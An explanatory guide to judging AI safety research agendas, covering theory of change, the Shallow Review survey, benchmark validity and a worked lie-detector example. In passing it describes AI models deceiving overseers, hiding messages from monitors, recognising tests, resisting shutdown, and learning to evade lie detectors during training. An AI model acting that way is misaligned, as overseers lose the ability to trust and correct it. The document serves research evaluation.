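# How to evaluate AI safety research agendas: theory of change, assumed AI progress, timelines and spillovers

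## Research agendas and the people who have to judge them

An AI safety research agenda is a set of research questions that people pursue together to make advanced AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. It is larger than a single project or paper, and several organisations may work on it at once. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series of surveys, sorts a year of technical work into about 70 agendas, ranging from retraining today's chatbots to pure mathematics. Funders, laboratories and researchers have to choose among them before anyone has built the AI systems that the research is for.

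### Alignment, catastrophic risk and theory of change

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Writers use the word for both a property and an activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the work of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and uses "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening when necessary. The distinction between alignment and control matters because some agendas aim at safety without alignment. Control researchers typically assume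 that the AI is misaligned and is trying to subvert its safeguards, and ask how to get useful work out of it anyway.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large or irreversible harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Bengio and colleagues treat risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so research can lower it by making a disaster less likely or less severe. They describe loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Much technical safety research addresses that scenario, and some addresses deliberate misuse, for example by trying to remove knowledge of virology from a model.

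A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which a piece of research would lower catastrophic risk. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, uses the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. According to Arb Research, roughly, this reasoning is a readable signal of what the model intends, so a supervisor (human or AI) can read it, spot misbehaviour and act before any harm results. This fails if the written reasoning does not reflect the reasoning that actually produces the answer, or if training pressure makes the text unreadable.

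A project is smaller than an agenda. For example, one team's test of whether a detector can catch a model lying is a project within the wider agenda of building lie detectors, for which Arb Research lists eleven outputs in a year. The boundaries are loose, and Arb Research concedes that an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or just the social ties among its leaders and collaborators. Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network, is very coherent, while the enormous effort to improve models by repeated retraining has no leader, and the people in it may not think of it as an agenda.

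A company's whole safety plan, on the other hand, includes several agendas and much that is not research, such as security and decisions about what to release. Twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain measures if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. They commit the company to having safeguards but don't explain how to invent them. Arb Research therefore lists a company's framework separately from its public alignment agenda. In late 2025, Google DeepMind had both, while OpenAI had a framework but only one researcher's personal views as an agenda.

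### Four kinds of agenda

The largest body of work tries to correct a model after its main training. A language model first learns patterns from a vast amount of data (pre-training), and developers then refine its behaviour (post-training). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people rate the model's answers and developers reward it for the kind people prefer. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this sort of work and lists the assumptions behind it, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers without practice. AI has recently taken on some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers propose training methods and data against ten measurable failures, including deception,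 sycophancy (flattering the user) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. A well-known objection, from the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, is that RLHF makes problems less visible. An organisation that trains away every problem it notices may be left with problems that are hard to notice. Better benchmark scores cannot answer this objection, because benchmarks measure only failures that somebody already knows how to detect.

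Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings instead of judging it by its output alone. The more ambitious approach is reverse engineering, in which they split a network into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and check by experiment that the components have the predicted effects. They hope this will let them predict how a model will act in unfamiliar situations and audit it with high confidence. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) entry covers a more modest approach, whose practitioners give up on complete understanding and build lightweight tools for particular problems. These include probes, which detect a single concept such as deception in the model's internal activity, and steering vectors, which push that activity in a chosen direction. Sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's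 activity into separate readable concepts, were at the centre of one of the busiest agendas of 2025, with 44 outputs in Arb Research's list. In one of that year's papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority.

Scalable oversight means trying to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. RLHF works only as long as raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and few raters could do that for a long proof or a large piece of software. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Its proponents bet that, in the limit, a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one, so the judge can get trustworthy work from untrusted debaters. Another approach uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The theory of change in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's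 *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) entry has three steps: find techniques that supervise superior models better than RLHF does, track whether they fail as capabilities increase, and keep the stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak oversight and measuring where it breaks. The case for debate that Arb Research reproduces describes its aims as necessary but probably not sufficient for safe AGI, meaning AI that matches people at almost all cognitive tasks.

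Work on agent foundations is mathematics and philosophy. Researchers look for exact definitions of concepts such as agency, optimisation and abstraction that would hold for any agent, whatever it is made of. From these they hope to derive impossibility results and the conditions that any aligned system must meet, and eventually designs that stay safe even when a system reflects on itself. In her learning-theoretic agenda, for example, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy seeks a single theory that covers both humans and the AIs we would want, and that defines what it means for two such agents to be aligned. Progress is hard to measure because no test score goes up when a definition improves. The work is attractive because a theorem about agents in general might still apply after developers change how they build AI.

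### The Shallow Review

An evaluator will probably start with Arb Research's survey, the closest thing the field has to a shared catalogue. The table shows the main parts of an example entry, on chain-of-thought monitoring.

| Field | What it holds | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | How the research would lower risk | Supervisors read a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour before it does harm |
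| General approach | Engineering, behavioural, cognitive, or maths and philosophy | Engineering |
| Target case | How hard alignment is in the situation where the agenda would help | Average |
| Problems addressed | Items from a standing list of "orthodox alignment problems" | A superintelligence could fool human supervisors or hack software ones; a confined AI could smuggle itself out |
| Critiques | Published objections | Four papers, on unfaithful or unreadable reasoning |
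| Funders | Who pays | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Estimated staff | Full-time equivalents | 10–100 |
| Outputs | The year's papers and posts | 17 |

At the easy end of the target cases, a model's written reasoning is faithful and deception at the first attempt is hard. In the worst case, power-seeking is common and models deceive their overseers from the start, perhaps with messages hidden in ordinary text. "Pessimistic" lies in between. These labels and the list of problems addressed are Arb Research's best guesses, and the people running an agenda might well reject them. The staff figures are also rough (the example spans a factor of ten), but they are one of the few available measures of how crowded an agenda is.

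The word "shallow" in the title is fair, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to filter and sort them, and kept about 800. Ten friends read the draft, and the reviewers then asked 50 technical people for a quick look at their own areas. The survey leaves out misuse, policy and security, and Arb Research admits that it mostly captures work developed enough to write a paper about, which disadvantages young and speculative agendas. Arb Research also warns that the survey's coverage of critiques is likely to be severely lacking. An agenda with no critiques in its entry may be one that nobody has criticized in print.

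At least one entry, on AE Studio's "Neglected Approaches" agenda, contained outright errors. The agenda is a search for promising ideas that other researchers have overlooked. After publication, a reader from the company pointed out that the three listed outputs had working links but titles that matched no real paper or post. The one listed critique did not seem to exist either, and its link was the kind of placeholder a language model produces. The reader could not tell how many other entries had the same problem. In the revised version, Arb Research gives three different titles and leaves the critiques field blank. The damage was small, but anyone who had relied on the entry would have considered an objection that no one had made. The review is useful for finding papers, but it does not replace reading them.

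### Who judges, and why scientific merit is not enough

Charitable funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funded the Shallow Review, decide which groups get grants, each using its own criteria. Government bodies also award grants. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, funds outside research as well as doing its own. Laboratories decide where to put staff and computing power. Individual researchers decide what to spend years working on, and their choices may matter more than they seem to. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they are going to work on.

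All of them could, in principle, ask what a scientific journal asks, which is whether the work is correct, original and rigorous. In most sciences those criteria are largely sufficient, because researchers can run experiments to decide between competing theories, and engineers can judge a bridge design mostly by whether the bridge stands up. Safety research lacks this check where it matters most, because the systems it is ultimately about do not exist yet. Researchers test their methods on present models and disagree about how much they can infer from the results. The most optimistic think that a method which aligns today's systems will align later ones, and the most pessimistic think that its success today is no evidence at all. If the first sufficiently powerful system turns out to be misaligned, there may also be no second attempt.

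Current models are already becoming harder to test. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often said it was being tested, and concluded that its own evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. So even a rigorous experiment can fail to show whether a model is aligned.

Judging research on merit also leaves out what happens to a result afterwards. Bengio and colleagues write in the same document that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods that developers had not adopted. A correct and original paper may come too late or concern a kind of AI that nobody builds. Good safety research could even do harm. Some people worry that successful control would suppress small early failures that might otherwise have served as a warning.

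### Six questions

An evaluator therefore has to ask about the world the research will land in as well as about the research. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Does it deliver in time, before the systems it is meant to make safe are in use?
2. Does it apply to the AI that gets built?
3. Is it used by the developers or governments whose decisions matter?
4. How much risk does it remove, if all of that goes well?
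5. What is half of it worth, if the agenda falls short of its main aim?
6. What does it cost in faster AI?

An agenda delivers its full benefit only if timing, fit and use all work out. The chance of that is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones going well. If each is 50%, the overall chance is one in eight. An agenda's value also depends on how much risk it would remove, so one that is unlikely to succeed can still be better than the alternatives if it would remove a great deal.

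The value of partial success adds to the total and deserves a separate estimate, because ambitious agendas will often miss their main aim but produce something useful along the way. For example, interpretability researchers who never fully understand a model may still build a probe that detects some lies. The harm from speeding up AI progress must be subtracted, and it can occur even when the safety work fails. For some agendas, the benefit and the harm are hard to separate. The stated theory of change of AE Studio's "Neglected Approaches" is to look for methods that improve alignment and capabilities at the same time. Developers would have good reason to adopt such a method because it improves capabilities, but that improvement might also bring dangerous systems closer.

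## Stating what success would look like

These questions can't be answered until somebody says what the agenda would produce, and many agendas leave that open. One agenda in the Shallow Review concerns the variety of human values and cultures. In Arb Research's summary, its theory of change is to use democratic and pluralist principles to guide AI development "somehow", which is too vague for anyone to judge whether it has succeeded or failed. The agenda on heuristic explanations is much easier to judge. Its researchers try to formalise explanations of what a neural network does and to automate the search for them. They currently aim for a method that predicts properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network. Its predictions must be certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from running the network on many samples. In a few years a critic can check whether such a method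 exists.

### Five things to write down

An evaluator can turn a looser aim into something similar by writing down five things, preferably with the researchers and before any results come in.

The final product may be a theorem, a training method, a measurement or a decision rule, and each needs something different to be useful. A theorem needs evidence that real systems satisfy its assumptions. Some theorists try to prove that a safety process will meet a given specification in the limit of unlimited data, training time and network capacity. Real processes have limited resources, so the theorists also need to show how quickly the process approaches the specification as resources grow. A training method has to work better than what developers already use. A measurement has to measure the right thing. A decision rule, such as "do not release a model that fails this audit", needs a trustworthy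 measurement and someone who will follow the rule.

A research agenda should describe the problem its product would solve narrowly enough that readers can see which problems would remain. For example, a perfect lie detector would expose a model that conceals its goals, but it would not give the model better goals. The target case, explained below, shows how hard the researchers assume alignment to be.

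Milestones are intermediate results that would make the final product more likely. A good milestone has a threshold and a rough date, and the researchers could miss it. "Build a benchmark" is a weak milestone because a team can do it on schedule and be no closer to its goal. If it is easy to imagine a team meeting a milestone while its agenda remains hopeless, the milestone probably measures activity rather than progress.

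The last thing to state is what result would make the researchers stop or change method. This is best settled early, because a disappointing result can always be blamed on something else, such as the dataset or a model that was too weak. Researchers do sometimes change course. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. A few funders now ask about this in advance. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, invites work on what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), and on what would falsify the claim that the detector is reliable enough.

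### Average, pessimistic and worst case

Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so it makes sense to think of a distribution of possible difficulties. An agenda's target case is the part of that distribution in which the agenda would help. Arb Research takes the idea from the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

Inoculation prompting is an average-case agenda. Its researchers worry that a model that learns one mild form of misbehaviour in training will become more inclined to misbehave in general. They therefore ask for the mild misbehaviour in the training prompt, so that the model is following a request when it misbehaves. The Arb Research entry lists many supporting assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth, that no hidden optimiser with its own goals forms inside the model, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. If all the assumptions hold, a fall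 in misbehaviour under ordinary conditions is good evidence that the method works.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives its *Lie and deception detectors* entry a pessimistic target case, in which a model may mislead its supervisors but something in its internal activity or answers still reveals the deception. A low rate of visible misbehaviour is then weak evidence that the model is honest, because a good liar would produce one too. Researchers have to test their detectors on models that have learned to lie.

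Heuristic explanations are again a good example for the worst case, because their proponents hope for alignment methods with worst-case certificates. In the worst case, models may deceive from the start and even manipulate their own training. Good average performance then helps little if the model can find the one situation in which the method fails. One way to work on this is to propose a training algorithm on paper, look for any plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned model, and then repair or abandon the algorithm. This can go quickly, because inventing one failure is easier than finding out how a model behaves in general. It also requires few assumptions about future AI. But the standard is so high that possibly no algorithm can meet it.

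The labels can mislead. Arb Research calls the easy end "optimistic" in its definitions but "average" in its entries, which makes favourable assumptions sound like a forecast of the typical outcome. A worst-case label can also make an agenda look better than it is. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives one to *AI deception evals*, which covers demonstrations that current models can learn to deceive. Critics call the scenarios "artificial and contrived". These demonstrations may help somebody prepare for the worst case, but a thoroughly deceptive model might recognise the test and behave well. It is better to ask whether the product would still work in the target case than whether the researchers have that case in mind.

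### The "orthodox problems"

Researchers describe the problem they are solving in their own terms, which makes it hard to see where agendas overlap and which problems they all leave out. A fixed list of problems makes both easier to see. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) page lists 13, drawn from David "davidad" Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). Dalrymple described how his own programme, Safeguarded AI, would address each problem if it proved feasible. The table shows six of them.

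| Problem | Agendas aimed at it | Dalrymple's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 | Prove bounds on the probability of failure instead of testing samples |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | Have people audit formal specifications, not the apparent results of plans |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | Specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks |
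| A capable agent has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 | Build in a shutdown timer instead of a button |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 | Negotiate the objectives internationally and control computing hardware |
| Plans that would be good enough may be too complex for people to check | 0 | Have people check the specification and software check the plan |

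The counts show where agendas are crowded and where there are gaps, though 29 agendas aimed at a problem may still leave most of it unsolved. A success statement should be specific enough to attract detailed objections, as Dalrymple's answers did. One reader doubted that anybody could run formal checks on a model of the world with so many possible states. Dalrymple agreed that existing methods would not scale well, and said the hard part was finding a framework in which to model the world at all. Another asked how, without first settling what human values are, anyone could specify a catastrophe in which AI persuasion drives everyone effectively insane.

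Critics usually object that the list carries the assumptions of one school. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety acknowledges this, calling the problems "noncanonical" and describing each as a core challenge or assumption in one particular view of the field. Several concern "pivotal processes", deliberate actions sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe. Somebody who expects safety to come from many gradual improvements may see no need for such a process, so it would be odd to mark their agenda down for not supplying one. Other researchers reject the framing altogether. One group in Arb Research's survey holds that many of the classical problems come from a "type error" about human values, the belief that we can separate values from actual practices and institutions. The list also omits failures that emerge when many AI systems interact and none of them is trying to cause harm, although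 Schmidt Sciences treats these as a priority.

Dalrymple's list therefore works best as a check for omissions. Researchers can say which problems they would remove, which they leave to others and which they think are mistaken. Counting the ticks would mostly measure how much an agenda agrees with Dalrymple.

### When a benchmark is a good milestone

Empirical agendas often use benchmark scores as milestones. A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. To be a good milestone, it needs construct validity, meaning it measures the property it is meant to measure, and predictive validity, meaning its scores predict how a model will later behave in real use. Consistent scores are not enough, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it is meant to cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

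Benchmarks often have poor construct validity, meaning they are poor measures of the concept they are supposed to test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order, but agreement between benchmarks of the same safety concept was often weak. The ranking on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, was more like the rankings on reasoning tests than those on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias benchmark when they release a model. A team that chose a higher BBQ score as its milestone might reach it just by making the model better at reasoning.

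Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since two tests can reasonably define the same concept differently. Sometimes, though, the concept seems to combine several distinct traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and reports that several traits predict the responses far better than one does. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compares five benchmarks, reports more encouraging results for concrete harms but finds that validity fails substantially for categories that depend on norms or context. A success criterion such as "the model refuses more harmful requests" therefore needs to specify which requests.

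Predictive validity is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what happens after the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass rates. Those rates don't reflect how often a situation arises or how bad a failure would be. The paper accounts for frequency by multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Although these refusal rates are similar, the formula gives about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate or toxicity.

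They also found that about 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance. That may be fine for an agenda that targets the average case, but one that targets the worst case is mostly about failures that nobody has thought of yet.

### An example: detecting lies

Suppose a team asks for money to work on "better lie detection" for language models. With that goal, almost any positive result would count as success. A testable goal might be that the detector catches 90% of lies and falsely flags at most 1% of honest answers, when tested on models it was not developed on and kinds of lie it was not trained on. The exact figures are debatable.

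Without a limit on false alarms, a detector could catch every lie by flagging everything. The limit matters a great deal because lies may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 lies and raises about 1,000 false alarms. A team of auditors could perhaps handle that many. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that when researchers trained detectors on one dataset and used them on another, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen models exceeded 30% at the same catch rate. In the example, a 30% rate would mean about 30,000 honest answers to investigate.

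Detectors can also do much worse on new kinds of lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. AUROC is the chance that a random lie gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes can transfer better to new models. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one model family and tested on another scored between 0.87 and 0.98 across three families. This test comes closest to the "models it was not built on" requirement, but the lies came from roleplay, and AUROC does not measure how many lies a detector would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate.

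#### What counts as a lie

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples of deception they can label confidently enough to test a detector. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have learned a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a secret agent may just be playing the part. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that its false statement is sincere. A detector could score well on all of these examples and still miss strategic deception, so the test would lack construct validity.

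In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to address part of this problem. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so they trained 13 of their own. One kind acts on a hidden belief that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, which suggests that the belief affects more than its answers to direct questions.

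Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. Two were probes on the model's internal activity, one of them applied as the model answers the question "did you lie?". The third used the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was a separate language model that judged the written reasoning and the answer. For comparison, they also prompted 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia the models knew, and all four detectors tended to detect those lies better in more capable models.

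The models trained to lie gave much worse results. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe (internal activity) | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only conversations where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, so a detector that reads the reasoning had an unfair advantage.

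#### Which aim do the detectors meet?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two aims for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it only picks up something that accompanies lying. The "strong hope" is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as an at least 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current detectors are far from meeting the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

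None of these results meets the testable aim above. Cooney and colleagues fitted every trainable detector separately to each model, so they did not test those detectors on unfamiliar models. They also found that an earlier study, which had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, had set its threshold incorrectly. The corrected figure was 73.2%. Either figure would have met an aim stated only as "better lie detection".

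The right threshold also depends on what people will do with the detector. An auditor might find even a weak detector useful for deciding where to look. Using the same detector to train a model is riskier, because the model may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) reports that training with accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, but training with poor ones led to more than 80% of responses being deceptive.

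Researchers disagree on how much of this every paper should cover. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of roughly 25 researchers who voted on standards for research on detecting deception. They strongly supported documenting how a method transfers to new conditions. They were split on whether papers should state the intended balance between false alarms and missed lies, with seven calling it essential, five desirable and two neither. Most voted against expecting papers to report what happens when developers train a model against the detector, because many saw that as a major research question of its own. That seems reasonable for a single paper, but an agenda that proposes to use detectors in training has to address the question.

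A full success statement for the team might look like this:

| | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Final product | Better lie detection | A detector with a threshold fixed before testing |
| Problem removed | Deceptive AI | Models that tell auditors things they believe to be false |
| Target case | None given | Pessimistic: models have learned to lie, but not to evade this detector |
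| Milestone | Higher benchmark scores | 90% of lies caught at 1% false alarms, on new models and new kinds of lie |
| Reason to stop | None given | After two years, the detector adds nothing to what auditors find without it |

The last row reflects Cooney and colleagues' own view that building harder tests for auditing in general may be more valuable than continuing to work on lie detection. They also see limits to probes that examine a single layer of a network. After heavy tuning, the best such probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on prompted lies from one large model, GLM 5.1, which they consider too low for the strong hope. They suggest trying methods that use more of the network.

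### How much to ask of early work

Lie detection is a fairly mature subject, and it may be unreasonable to expect a statement like this from researchers in a younger one. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, argues that nobody yet understands alignment well enough to write a workable end-to-end agenda, meaning one that covers every step from present research to safe AI. He thinks anyone who now claims to have one is probably ignoring the hard parts. He would like a theory of agents that resembles thermodynamics, which sets limits on every possible heat engine regardless of design. He also distrusts listing likely failures and proposing a fix for each, because he thinks the fatal failures will be ones that nobody listed.

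A serious objection to the procedure above is that researchers who must name milestones will tend to name them for the parts of the problem they already understand, and funders will then favor those parts. The problems with safety benchmarks suggest that clear targets often measure the wrong thing. Important questions can also stay vague for a long time. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says that some questions about a model's tendency to misbehave are vague or ill-defined, but that the answers might still be critical to deployment decisions.

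One reply is that researchers can revise an end-to-end plan as they learn. Wentworth's objection is also narrower than it may sound, since he thinks that identifying necessary subquestions is much easier than planning the whole route, and that building a great theory without any empirical feedback is rarely useful in practice. An evaluator can therefore ask what the researchers would learn if they failed, instead of demanding a complete plan.

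Researchers doing exploratory work can usually describe what success or failure would look like. A theorist who never finds a training algorithm that works even in the worst case may still find a simple case in which misalignment seems unavoidable, which would show other researchers what a working method has to overcome. Arb Research's survey lists Wentworth under an agenda to develop a theory of how minds form concepts and how one system's concepts translate into another's. This agenda has no benchmark, but its supporters could say in advance that the hope of finding human concepts inside an AI and pointing it at them would look much weaker if separately trained systems turned out to have concepts that couldn't be translated into each other's.

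A negative result is most informative when the researchers have planned to find out why it happened, because different causes call for different research. Cooney and colleagues reran one of their tests on models that had only been prompted to keep the user's gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on these, so the extra training probably caused it to fail on the other models. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly even on the prompted models, which suggests that they are poor at detecting this kind of lie however it arises.

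Some early agendas will have no account of what success would look like. A funder may still back them because the researchers are good, but should then set a date to reconsider, since no result will prompt a review.

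## Tracing the path from a result to lower catastrophic risk

A lie detector that meets every target in a success statement improves safety only if someone runs it on a model that poses a serious risk, believes the result and acts on it. A theory of change sets out these steps so that an evaluator can check each one separately.

### Where the method comes from

The method comes from the evaluation of social programmes. American foundations and governments had long paid for ambitious neighbourhood programmes to help children and families, but evaluators struggled to tell whether they worked. Carol Weiss argued in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) that this was largely because nobody had spelled out the assumptions behind the programmes. If the people running a programme wrote down each small change they expected on the way to the final goal, evaluators could check whether those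 changes happened.

The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), a guide to evaluation for civil servants, recommends tracing a chain from inputs to outputs, outcomes and final impact, and noting the assumptions behind each step and the strength of the evidence for them. In safety research, the inputs are salaries and computing power, and the output might be a new method. The outcomes are changes in what developers do, and the impact is lower catastrophic risk. The guide also suggests writing a "negative programme theory", which lists the reasons why each step might not happen. To measure a programme's effect, evaluators then consider what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual.

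Evaluators of a social programme in schools can eventually compare its pupils with similar pupils elsewhere, but nobody can make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has not happened. Evaluators of safety research must therefore always rely on judgement for the last step in the chain, the link to lower catastrophic risk.

### A worked chain

The table applies the method to a team building a lie detector. All the values are illustrative.

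| Link | What has to be true | How it might fail | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | The detector catches 90% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, on new models and new kinds of lie | Future models lie in ways the team never tested | 0.3 |
| Someone with power over an AI system adopts it | A leading developer runs the detector before release and acts on alarms | Managers overrule the alarms to meet a release date | 0.5 |
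| Nobody else would have supplied it | No other team would have built an equally good detector in time | The developer would have built its own | 0.6 |
| It changes an outcome that matters | Catastrophic risk falls, for example from 10% to 9% | The developer retrains the model until it lies undetectably | 1 percentage point |

Multiplying the first three values gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, so the expected reduction in risk is 0.09 percentage points, or 9 chances in 10,000. Even a reduction this small could be well worth the money if the project is cheap and the harm is human extinction.

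A fixed increase in probability helps most at the least likely step. Raising the chance that the method works by 0.1 brings the total to 0.12 points, while the same increase in the chance of adoption brings it to about 0.11. Adoption may still be easier to improve, for example by asking a developer's auditors what they need before the team builds anything.

A result is adopted when someone who can change what happens to a model uses it to decide what to do. Citations from other researchers don't count, although they may lead to adoption later. It also doesn't count if a company runs a detector but ignores its output.

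People often forget the counterfactual because it has nothing to do with the quality of the work. Several groups already study lie detection, so 0.6 may be too high. The counterfactual is also rarely all or nothing. If another team would have produced the same detector two years later, the funding lets people use it two years earlier, which could matter a great deal or not at all depending on when dangerous systems arrive.

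### Two mistakes in multiplying

Multiplying the values is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier links held. Otherwise the evaluator is treating connected events as independent. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a British case in which two babies in the Clark family died. A paediatrician squared the chance of one crib death, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million. But crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings, so two deaths in one family were much more likely than that.

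The links in a research chain are also correlated. Suppose lies are equally likely to be easy or hard to detect. If they are easy to detect, the team has a 0.5 chance of success, and there is a 0.4 chance that nobody else would have succeeded. If they are hard to detect, these chances are 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.3 and 0.6, as in the table. But most of the team's successes come in the easy case, where other teams would probably have succeeded too. The chance that the detector works and nobody else would have supplied it is therefore 0.14 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8), compared with 0.18 from multiplying the averages. This lowers the agenda's value from 0.09 points to 0.07.

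The estimate can also be too low. Developers are easier to persuade to use a detector that works well, so an adoption figure averaged over good and bad detectors understates adoption of a good one.

The other mistake is to list so many steps that any plan looks hopeless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance at best, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

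Yudkowsky gives several reasons why this happens. People find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the early stages went well. Watching Trump win four stages would teach them a lot about his support, but they tend to keep their old opinion when they only suppose that he has won them. People are also reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. They also overlook alternative routes to the outcome. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

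An evaluator could easily do this to the lie-detector team by splitting adoption into five steps: someone at the company reads the paper, engineers reproduce the result, managers approve it, the company builds it into its audits, and auditors act on the alarms. Giving each step a reasonable-sounding probability of 0.7 lowers the estimated chance of adoption from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the agenda's estimated value from 0.09 points to 0.03, even though the agenda hasn't changed. The five probabilities would have to average about 0.87 to match the original 0.5.

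Some people dispute that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's worst example of it was Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did depend on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

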